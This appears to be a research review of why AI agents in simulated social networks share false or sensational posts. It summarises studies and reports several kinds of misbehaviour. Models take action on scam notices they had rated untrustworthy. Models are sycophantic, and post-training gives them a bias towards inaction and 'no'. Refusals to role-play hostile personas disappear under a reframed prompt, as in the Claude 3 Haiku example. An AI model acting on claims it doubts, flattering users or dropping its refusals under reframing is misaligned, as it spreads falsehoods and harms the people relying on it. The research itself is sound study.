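Suppose that during post-training a model is asked to write an article claiming that a town's water is poisoned. The demonstration answer declines and sets out the evidence, and raters mostly prefer careful answers to similar requests, so training makes the model less likely to write alarming, unsupported claims. This tendency could carry over to sharing even if the training never involves a share button because, as Barolo explains, training on demonstrations updates all of a model's parameters, and the model uses the same parameters to choose from a menu.

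How far the training carries over to sharing depends on what the model has learned. If it has learned only to avoid writing false sentences, it has no reason to avoid the output "share post 7", which makes no claim. It does have a reason if it has learned to avoid helping falsehoods reach people. Researchers could test this by asking a model to write the lead post from Millbrook and, in a separate session, offering it the finished post to share. If the model declines to write the post but readily shares it, little has carried over.

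Developers' published rules on uncertainty mostly concern what a model asserts. OpenAI ranked giving no answer below a hedged right answer but above any wrong one in the Model Spec it first published in 2024. An agent that applied this ranking to its feed would not share posts it thought were probably false, although sharing a neighbour's post is not the same as answering a question. Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that Claude should have calibrated confidence and sincerely assert only what it believes. That standard doesn't cover role-play that a user has set up, and an agent playing a teacher in a simulation is role-playing. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a real drawback. A model could follow these rules and still share the lead post.

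### Helpfulness and guessing

Other parts of post-training should make agents share more. MOSAIC's prompt invites agents to share surprising news, and a model trained to be helpful has learned to do what prompts suggest. Raters also tend to reward agreeable answers, which can make a model sycophantic, or willing to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. The effect on sharing depends on whom the agent agrees with. An agent might share the lead post to support a worried parent, or skip it to avoid a quarrel with the council. Barolo notes that some preference data come not from paid raters but from Reddit upvotes, which reward popular comments whether or not they are accurate.

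Common benchmarks also discourage caution, because they reward guessing over admitting ignorance. To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 77%, the deduction would be 3.35 points, the penalty for an error implied by GPT-4o's abstentions in Kumaran and colleagues' quiz. Benchmarks don't usually score sharing, so any effect on what agents share would again have to carry over from answering questions.

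NewsGuard's audits show how quickly the balance between caution and helpfulness can change. The company regularly tests ten leading chatbots with prompts based on false claims in the news, including prompts like those a propagandist might write. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to 0%. Chatbots repeated the false claim in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18%, and debunked it in response to 65%, up from 51%.

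The end of refusals can't explain the whole increase in falsehoods, because the share of answers that repeated the false claim also rose, from 26% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, when refusals are excluded. Part of the cause may be web search, which lets a chatbot answer questions about recent events but also exposes it to unreliable sites. The audits therefore don't isolate the effect of training, but they show that a result about cautious chatbots from 2024 may not apply to the same companies' products a year later.

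### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In their first study, Cheung and colleagues tested a representative US sample of 285 people and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

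The size of the effect is clearest in questions about helping others, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In some questions, the altruistic choice is to do nothing, such as staying in a job you hate because it helps many people. In others, the altruistic choice is to act. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

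The models were also biased towards answering "no", which Cheung and colleagues examined in a second study with 474 people. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In one, a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. The typical model answered "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. Rewording the questions this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

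The fourth study looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned for chat, and Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. The chat version had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no", while the other two did not (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

A base model could look unbiased simply because its answers are close to random, which would make it choose inaction about half the time. Centaur makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because it was trained to predict people's choices. Its results also show that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases, so the content of the training matters. But tuning for chat combines instruction-following, helpfulness and safety, and we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the model prefer inaction. The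 comparison also covers only one family of models.

### How much the bias varies

Post-trained models differ greatly in how much they favour inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, even though the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

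| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

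A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time and action in both versions 25% of the time, so the difference between the first two columns is a better guide than the first column alone. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini, the model used for the agents in Li and colleagues' simulation, strongly favours inaction. Llama 3.1 70B favours it only slightly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash favours action.

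In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both versions less often than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training. They also didn't compare training stages.

These percentages probably overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary decisions. Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers from five schools of ethics disagreed. The models chose inaction in both versions of these dilemmas 30% of the time on average, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The score also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for saying "no", because doing nothing always meant answering "no".

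The bias also depended on the prompt. The average bias fell when Lee and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle, before answering. The bias rose when the models had to give a tentative answer first and then argue against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that first chooses inaction may go on to justify it. If this applies to feeds, an agent that gives its reasons before choosing its actions might share more than one that chooses first.

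### What inaction bias would do to sharing

In most simulators, a post goes unshared if the agent does nothing, so a preference for inaction would reduce sharing. If a researcher asks "Would you share this post?", a preference for answering "no" would reduce it further. The preference for "no" matters less in MOSAIC, where agents choose from a menu instead of answering yes or no.

Inaction bias should also reduce likes and comments, but MOSAIC's matched study found no clear difference in either. Peng and colleagues' digital twins reported more willingness to share than people did. Neither result suggests a strong general preference for doing nothing, but both experiments drew participants' attention to particular posts or headlines. An agent working through a long feed may be more likely to take no action.

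Inaction bias could also contribute to the gap between true and false posts if it is stronger when the agent is unsure. Lee and colleagues found that models chose inaction more often on dilemmas where simulated philosophers disagreed more. If doubtful posts have the same effect as difficult dilemmas, agents would leave them alone and share the posts they find easy to judge. Inaction bias would then be part of the confidence explanation rather than an alternative to it.

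A high sharing threshold can come from either fear of error or a preference for inaction. If an agent loses k whenever it acts, its best threshold rises from C/(B + C) to (C + k)/(B + C), where B is still the gain from sharing a true claim and C the loss from sharing a false one. An agent with B = 1, C = 3.35 and k = 0 has a threshold of 0.77, and so does one with B = 1, C = 1 and k = 0.54. They would share the same posts, even though the first holds back because it gives errors more weight and the second mostly because it dislikes acting.

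The two agents would behave differently if the software shared every post unless the agent cancelled it. The first agent would still let through only claims it is at least 77% sure of. For the second, cancelling would now be the action that carries the penalty k, so its threshold would fall to (C − k)/(B + C), or 0.23. If both were 55% confident in the lead post, the first would cancel it and the second would let it through. A platform that automatically reposted content through its agents could therefore spread many more doubtful claims than an ordinary simulation would predict.

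### Narrower behaviour

Post-training might also reduce sharing by making a model's choices more uniform. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets covering opinions, moral choices, economic decisions and other topics. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming people chose every option equally often.

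Hu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of 13 models. Post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied, and post-training made the predictions worse above a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Normalised entropy measures how evenly answers are spread, from 0 if everyone agrees to 1 if every option is equally popular. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 24% to 76%.

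Most decisions about sharing are less evenly split than that. If 5% of the people who see a post share it, the normalised entropy is 0.29. The SimBench results therefore give little reason to think that post-training makes models worse at predicting that most people won't share an ordinary post. They raise more concern about posts that people are split on sharing, which may include the controversial ones that researchers most want to study.

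The comparison has a weakness, because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, but asked post-trained models to state percentages. They found that stating percentages worked better for post-trained models, so using different methods is a fair way to get each model's best prediction. But an agent in a feed has to choose whether to share a post, rather than state that 5% of teachers would share it. A model can predict a range of answers well and still choose the same answer every time.

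Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different aims of the two stages of training. Predicting text requires a model to give some probability to everything people might write, while reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating on the highest-scoring answers. They estimate that post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, but lowered them by 1.74 points by making answers less varied.

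Post-training that leads an agent to favor its most likely choice more strongly could make it look cautious, even if the training taught it nothing about misinformation. Suppose a base model shares 20% of true posts and 10% of false ones, and post-training squares the odds of each choice. The odds of sharing a true post fall from 1:4 to 1:16, so the agent shares 5.9% of true posts. It shares only 1.2% of false ones. The agent shares less overall, and is nearly five times as likely to share a true post as a false one, up from twice as likely.

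This process can strengthen an existing preference but can't reverse it. If the base model shared 10% of true posts and 17% of false ones, squaring the odds would leave it sharing 1.2% and 4.0%. So if base models do share false posts at a higher rate, something else in post-training must make agents favour true ones. If base models already slightly favour true posts, as most individual people may, narrower behaviour could account for much of the gap in MOSAIC.

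Some evidence suggests that narrowing affects behaviour more widely. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) report that instruction and preference training made different base models converge on a similar, limited range of behaviour. They cite La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), who studied how well open models imitate human personalities. Taillandier and colleagues also argue that post-training changes what agents do as well as how they talk, but the study they cite for this, by Li, Shirado and Das (2025), examined implicit bias in agents' decisions, which is only loosely related to sharing news.

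On SimBench, even the best models were very poor at predicting how people answer questions about conspiracy theories, and often did worse than assuming every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues link this to training that discourages such views. An agent told to play a conspiracy theorist may therefore share too little false content for its role. But the models in this comparison had all been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that their base versions would have done better.

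### Agents without safety training

If safety training were the main reason agents behave so mildly, removing it should make them more like real users. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used "uncensored" versions of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.2 3B so that its agents could discuss controversial topics without refusing. The 100 agents had political leanings and activity levels taken from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. Each simulation covered 21 virtual days, and each configuration ran ten times.

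The agents didn't reproduce the real users' hostility. Composta and colleagues scored the toxicity of replies and compared the pattern across political coalitions with the Twitter data. About 98% of the correlations for replies within coalitions, and 97% of those between coalitions, were not statistically significant. The agents' tone was also more neutral and less varied than the real users', and their opinions drifted towards neutral positions.

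The figure for replies within coalitions means little, because each correlation used only four values, one per coalition. With four values, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual level. The comparison between coalitions used twelve values, so a correlation of only about 0.58 would have been significant, and the lack of a match there is more informative. The agents overestimated the hostility between some coalitions and underestimated it between others, so they were not simply too polite.

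These results are evidence against the idea that refusals alone keep agents from behaving like people. They don't rule out an effect of safety training, because Composta and colleagues ran no agents on the standard versions of the models, which might have been even milder. Unlike base models, uncensored models are also trained to follow instructions, so they may keep other habits from post-training, such as agreeableness. Sharing a false story also differs from writing a hostile reply, because an agent can share one without being rude to anyone.

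### Testing one model before and after post-training

The most direct test would be to give the same posts to one model at each stage of its training. OLMo 2 would be a good choice because its developers have released its data, code and intermediate versions. Researchers could test the base model, then the version trained on demonstrations, then the one trained on preferences. To isolate the effect of safety training, they could also train two copies from the same starting point, leaving the safety examples out of one.

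A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so every version should get a text to complete. The text might describe the Millbrook teacher, quote a post and end with "After reading it, she decided to". Researchers would then compare the probabilities of "share it" and "scroll past". Using one method throughout would avoid the problem with the SimBench comparison. They should also try several wordings, and several model sizes because OLMo 2's base versions outperformed the post-trained ones in SimBench at 7 and 13 billion parameters but not at 32 billion.

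The posts should include matched true and false claims, and both alarming and harmless ones. If safety training makes agents wary of misinformation, adding the safety examples should reduce sharing of false posts more than true ones. If it makes them wary of alarming subjects, they should also share fewer alarming posts that are true. A general preference for inaction would reduce sharing of everything, but if the default were reversed so that posts went out unless agents stopped them, the same preference would lead agents to let them go out. If training instead makes behaviour less varied, posts that the base model shares less than half the time should be shared even less, and those it shares more than half the time should be shared more.

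Researchers would then need to repeat the test in an ordinary simulated feed, where post-trained models choose from a menu, and should count refusals separately from decisions not to share. Taillandier and colleagues propose a score for how well agents keep to their personas that multiplies how often the agent responds at all, how often it stays in character, and how well its valid responses fit the persona. These rates are more useful separately here, because an agent that refuses 30% of the time could get the same score as one that breaks character 30% of the time, but only the refusals would make a simulated network look quieter.

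Results from one company's model may not apply to another's. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Benedict Brady tested recent models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas. Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok carried out almost anything users asked for. All these models have been through post-training. If they differ as much in what they share as in what they agree to do, the effect of post-training on sharing will depend on which company did the training.

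## What makes agents share more false or sensational content?

A picture, a reckless persona or a direct request can each lead agents to share more false content. It is less clear how much more they would share on a real platform, because most of the experiments did not measure which posts agents pick from a feed. In the most direct test, agents shared true news more than false news on average, even after the researchers added pictures.

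### Pictures on political news

Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, tested four models that can read both images and text. The test used 500 items of US political news from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false, mostly from after mid-2024. Each item had a claim, its source, a short excerpt and a picture. The models played 25 personas, including a blank profile, and rated how likely each was to repost each item with and without the picture. Ten ratings per combination gave a million in total, which the researchers converted to yes or no.

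Adding the picture raised the sharing rate by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news in relative terms. False news started from a much lower rate. In percentage points, the rates rose by about 6 for false news and 3 for true news. The table shows simple averages of the rates that Plebe and colleagues published for eight topics.

| Model | False, text only | False, with picture | True, text only | True, with picture |
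|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 36% | 65% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | 35% | 67% | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 43% | 47% | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% | 75% | 84% | 91% |

On every topic, every model shared false news with a picture less often than true news without one. In the researchers' statistical model, pictures narrowed the gap in sharing rates between true and false news by about 2.5 percentage points.

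The content of the picture seems to matter, since a blank image made no significant difference. But the pictures came from the fact-checks, and many were probably tamer than those a person spreading a rumour would choose. For example, a claim about election bribery in Wisconsin came with a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg testifying to Congress. Someone promoting the Millbrook post about lead might use a photograph of brown water running from a school tap, which could affect agents more.

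Claude 3 Haiku was the only model for which pictures did not have a significantly larger effect on false news. Plebe and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's cautious safety training may explain this, but they did not test it. The work they cite also describes filters from 2025, while this version of Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024.

Whether an item was true explained 12.4% of the variation in sharing, compared with 0.6% for its topic and 0.2% for the persona's political party. Most of this news appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have relied only on remembered fact-checks. Some claims were still familiar, such as the claim that Donald Trump did not lose the 2020 election.

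The prompt may also have led the models to favour true news. Before each rating, the model had to consider whether the message fitted the persona's character and knowledge of the world. Peng and colleagues' digital twins favoured true headlines only after being asked about accuracy, and this instruction could have had a similar effect. Plebe and colleagues also note that false items were often more emotionally charged, so the models may partly have been avoiding controversy.

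### Reckless personas, anxious personas and refusals

Eight of the personas described a single personality trait. The psychopathic persona was described as bold, fearless and unconcerned by emotional or social consequences, with no reference to news or honesty. Yet on average it raised sharing more than any other trait, followed by narcissism. Anxious personas reduced sharing of both true and false news in three of the four models.

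Plebe and colleagues report these effects as correlations, such as 0.42 for psychopathy and −0.26 for anxiety. Their formula compares sharing rates with and without the persona, which would show whether the same items were popular in both cases rather than whether sharing rose. Sharing rates do rise in their plots for the psychopathic and narcissistic personas. The correlations are therefore more useful for ranking the traits than for judging the size of the effects.

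Political affiliation affected which news the agents shared more than how much they shared. Personas described as Democrats favoured true news, while those described as Republicans shared true and false news at similar rates. The researchers think the models learned this difference from real political discourse. The difference could also come from the choice of claims. If more of the false claims favoured Republicans, party loyalty would be enough to make the Republican personas share more false news.

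These results matter for simulations because a small minority of people share much of the false news. A simulation populated with mild-mannered teachers and plumbers leaves out most of that minority, and its agents could look more careful than real users for that reason alone.

Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly to play a hostile character and judge a conspiratorial claim. Safety training probably explains many of these refusals. The researchers changed the framing to get answers, and used the new framing for all their main results.

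The Wisconsin bribery claim illustrates the change. When Claude 3 Haiku played the psychopathic persona, it disagreed with sharing the claim in every answer under the direct framing and agreed in every answer under the new one. This is a single, hand-picked example, but the model, persona and claim were the same both times. Because the framing can change the answers, the percentages in the table may overestimate ordinary sharing. The comparison between items with and without pictures is more reliable, since both used the same framing.

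### Agents that rewrite the news

In some simulations, agents retell a story instead of sharing it. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten news articles along chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the version it received. Each agent had one of 21 personas. Some chains used the same persona for all 30 agents, and others mixed personas at random.

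An automated auditor checked whether each rewrite still contained the answers to ten factual questions about the original article. Each missing answer added one point. The researchers averaged the points over the chain of rewrites and called a score above 1 a "lie" and a score above 3 "propaganda".

In the single-persona chains, young parents had the worst average score, 5.48. Conservative religious leaders, lifestyle influencers and environmentalists also averaged above 3. Politically neutral news agencies, investigative journalists, and medical and technology experts averaged below 2. Among the articles, one on crime had the worst average score, 4.2, and one about a children's robotics competition had the best. The robotics article also had the best score in the mixed chains, and an article on artificial intelligence in debating had the worst, 8.07.

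The labels are misleading because an answer counts as lost whether an agent contradicts it or leaves it out. The young parent is told to "remove or downplay" material unsuitable for children, so it may drop the murder statistics from a crime report. That adds nothing false, but the score could still reach "propaganda". The sensationalist news agency, which is told to exaggerate, averaged only between 2 and 3, and an agent told that it may misunderstand things averaged below 2. A good measure of falsehood would probably have ranked both higher.

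Maurya and colleagues suggest that alarming news is easily distorted, and give crime as an example. But their crime article reported that violent crime had fallen. It also packed at least eight statistics into one paragraph, and statistics are easy to lose in a retelling.

About 85% of the mixed chains scored above 3, compared with 31% of the single-persona chains. The researchers conclude that mixed audiences can quickly turn small errors into severe misinformation. A simpler explanation is that mixed chains were more likely to include a persona that distorts the content. Each agent sees only the latest version, so if one agent drops a fact, later agents will struggle to restore it. If no persona appeared more than twice, every mixed chain contained at least 15 of the 21 personas, including at least two of the eight that averaged above 3 on their own. A chain of only medical experts contained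 none of those eight.

Rewriting also differs from resharing, in which an agent leaves the text unchanged and only decides whether to pass it on. The agents in these chains had to pass on every article, and all the original articles were real news. An agent that faithfully rewrote a hoax would get a perfect score even though it helped the hoax spread. The study can therefore show how details disappear, but not whether agents prefer to share true stories.

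### Acting on a notice after calling it untrustworthy

If low confidence keeps agents from acting, a model that calls a message untrustworthy shouldn't act on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Belief* (2026) with 196 false notices and a legitimate counterpart for each. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords, other credentials or payments, and 117 gave false information about schedules, locations or procedures. Each of five models rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars.

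| Model | Acted on false notices | Acted when it had rated them 3 or lower | Acted when not asked for a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% |

Four of the models were more likely to act on notices they rated as more credible, but models often acted on notices they had rated low. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected every false request for credentials or money, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, which it gave an average credibility rating of 1.7. Its decisions seem to have depended more on whether a request was recognisably dangerous than on how credible it rated the notice.

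Asking for a rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. An experiment that starts by measuring doubt may therefore make models more careful. Removing the direct request had a larger effect. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model only to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level overall, and legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. For notices the models distrusted, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67% to 27%.

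By contrast, making notices look more like scams lowered their credibility by about a point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. This small effect is hard to reconcile with the view that confidence controls behaviour.

A warning about misleading information cut harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 89% to 48%. Further training on examples of refusing false notices worked better. In tests on real scams and false claims, it reduced harmful actions from 78% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B. Without the preliminary rating, the trained Llama and Gemma models still acted on 71% and 44% of the scams and false claims, respectively.

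None of these tests measured sharing. A user's request also gives an assistant a reason to act that a post in a feed doesn't, and the assistant often can't check whether a meeting has moved. The nearest equivalent in Millbrook would be a parent telling an assistant, "Send this post about the lead to the other parents," and an agent that would have ignored the post in a feed might well send it.

The threshold rule can represent this by treating the request, like attention, as a reward for passing the claim on. If that reward equals the loss from passing on a false claim, the threshold falls to zero. With the softness from GPT-4o's quiz results, an agent with 20% confidence in the claim would then pass it on 73% of the time, so it could call the claim untrustworthy and still send it.

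### The same persona in a different format

A simulation can also give different results when researchers change details they expect not to matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, demonstrated this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The agents had a persona with instructions to maximise their long-term payoff. GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in plain prose, but 23.0% of the time when nearly the same instructions were in a bullet list.

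Changing the format moved cooperation by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by at most 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The change from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played another agent, and by an average of 27 points when it played four fixed computer strategies. A small difference in one agent's behaviour can change how the other responds, which then affects the first agent's next move.

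Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, which is more relevant to news than cooperation in a game. Over 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation could post, repost, reply or stay silent. When the researchers changed the format of the personas, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but the same post or user to respond to only 55.1% of the time.

A researcher who only counted reposts might therefore call the simulation stable, even if different posts were spreading. The high agreement on actions could also mean that the agents nearly always did the same thing, such as replying. The posts weren't labelled true or false, so the results don't show whether either format would favour misinformation.

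Changing how often agents were active also affected who interacted with whom in all four model families, and changing how much they remembered did so in three of them. The number of recommended posts in the feed had smaller effects. If an experiment changed the personas, the memory and the feed together, researchers could attribute a difference to the wrong one.

### When other agents have already shared a post

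In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) examined how other agents' behaviour affects sharing. All their agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompt described a user trying to maximise engagement. It also gave a short political opinion and the number of accounts followed by the user that supported it. The agent then answered yes or no to sharing the opinion.

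The researchers measured how many agents in a network of 1,000 had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. In a random network where each agent had about five contacts, the number needed ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% of agents, depending on which of four posts they saw, a 3.5-fold difference. In a network with a few highly connected agents, it ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, a 2.6-fold difference.

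If 10% of agents in the first network began by sharing "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the post would therefore usually reach most of the others, while the post that needed 20.6% would not. One reason is that agents with few contacts responded very differently to the four posts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, two about migration and one about defunding the police, the rate was at most 23%.

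Agents rarely shared a post when only a small fraction of their contacts had, despite being told to maximise engagement. They nearly always shared it when all their contacts had. The number of contacts also mattered. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

Repeated exposure also makes sharing more likely, because agents reconsidered a post each time another contact shared it. If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing at each of five exposures, its chance of sharing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agent can therefore look cautious in a test with a single exposure and still be likely to share a post it sees repeatedly.

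If a visible share count encouraged agents to share a post that was already popular, that could help explain the 31 shares of false posts in MOSAIC's run with a third-party fact-checker. Baumann and Starnini did not test that possibility, since all four of their posts were opinions. They also used only one prompt, so their results don't show how much the instruction to seek engagement contributed.

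### A stable disposition?

An agent that obeys an instruction to act may still be conservative by default. But every simulated agent has some kind of prompt, and if small changes to that prompt greatly alter what the agent shares, it makes little sense to treat one result as the model's underlying disposition.

The threshold rule gives a rough way to compare these changes. With the softness from GPT-4o's quiz, the shift in threshold is 0.205 times the change in the log-odds of acting. Adding a picture to false news lowers the threshold by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for Qwen2-VL. Omitting the credibility rating lowers it by about 17 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Removing a direct request to act on distrusted notices raises it by about 35 points. The softness probably differs between models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that a request can change an agent's threshold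 much more than a picture can.

Agents' preference for true news over false seems much more stable than the total amount they share. In Plebe and colleagues' experiment, all four models kept this preference when pictures were added, although some Republican personas lost it. The total amount shared depends on the agent's role, the request and what other agents do. An agent could therefore keep some preference for true news while spreading far more falsehood than agents did in MOSAIC's unmoderated run.

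Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers vary such choices before drawing conclusions, then classify each finding as robust, limited in scope, dependent on implementation or inconclusive. To test the agents' default restraint, researchers could show several models the same true and false posts while changing the persona's format, the picture, the request and the visible share count one at a time. If the amount shared varied with these changes but the agents always favoured true posts, their discernment would be robust but their restraint would not.

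## What do agents pass on when they mostly read one another?

Agents readily accept some false claims that reach them as search results or as messages from other agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one agent promoting an invented claim could convince most of nine others. Outside the laboratory, agents mostly read one another on the forum Moltbook. Researchers have counted comments, votes and disagreements there, but none of the studies below sorted posts into true and false, so this evidence is harder to interpret.

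### How many of the posters are really agents?

People strongly influence what Moltbook's accounts post. Besides configuring their own agents, some ran spam campaigns on the platform, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting alone. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt the agent at any time. For each of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The ratio was below 0.5 for 15.3% of authors, which suggests agents posting on a schedule, and above 1 for 54.8%, which suggests human prompting.

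The upper cut-off makes sense because an agent that wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time would score about √(1 − p), which is always below 1. The lower cut-off is too strict, because an agent that posts at half of its wake-ups would score 0.71. Interruptions can also make a regular agent look irregular. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours in early February, and an agent with nine 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap between posts would score 1.5. So the 15.3% figure is probably too low, and the 54.8% figure may be too high.

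*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Counts of agent activity on Moltbook therefore partly reflect what a few owners do.

### Gossip and disagreement

In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese forum used by people. They defined gossip as talk that judges someone who isn't part of the conversation, and had a language model label 1,500 random posts from each forum. Not counting gossip about human celebrities, 13.8% of PTT posts contained gossip, six times Moltbook's 2.3%. More than half of the Moltbook sample was automated traffic about cryptocurrency tokens. Without that traffic, Moltbook's rate rises to 5.3%, and PTT's is 2.6 times as high.

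Gossip rates depend heavily on a forum's topic. With celebrities excluded, PTT's rate ranged from 60% on a relationships board to 1.4% on a basketball board, which is lower than Moltbook's. But when Hua and colleagues included celebrities, every PTT board had at least twice Moltbook's rate, so the agents probably did gossip less. This is weak evidence about their regard for truth, because bare hearsay made up at most 1% of the gossip on either forum.

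The same study found that agents objected far less often than people. Among threads that opened with gossip and had at least one usable reply, 110 of 169 human threads (65.1%) contained a challenge to the original judgement, compared with 13 of 61 agent threads (21.3%). Agent threads were shorter, which leaves less room for objections, but people already objected more often in the first reply (26.0%, compared with 6.6% for agents). Human annotators disagreed with many of the model's labels. After correcting for this in several ways, Hua and colleagues still found that threads with a challenge were 1.5 to 3.6 times as common among people.

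A challenge didn't have to dispute a fact. In a PTT thread about insurance fraud at a group of maternity clinics, one user objected that the company deserved praise for raising the birth rate. Even so, a lack of challenges is a problem if nobody else is checking the claims. Agents that neither share nor challenge the Millbrook post about lead would keep it from spreading, but they also wouldn't ask to see the test results.

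### Negative and hostile posts

Negative posts get more comments on Moltbook. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a program to classify the tone of 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts averaged 1.54 comments, neutral ones 0.43 and positive ones 0.38.

Token spam may explain much of why neutral posts got fewer comments than negative ones. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that posts for a single token system made up 57% of all posts in Moltbook's first month. If that proportion held for the whole period, and all of those posts were neutral and got no comments, the other neutral posts would have averaged about 1.5 comments, nearly as many as the negative ones. These assumptions are extreme, and they wouldn't explain why positive posts got so few comments.

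Ben Chaabane and colleagues found that 53% of replies to negative content were neutral and only 30% were negative, which they call neutralisation. The negative share fell to 20% when they shuffled the replies at random, so some negativity did carry over.

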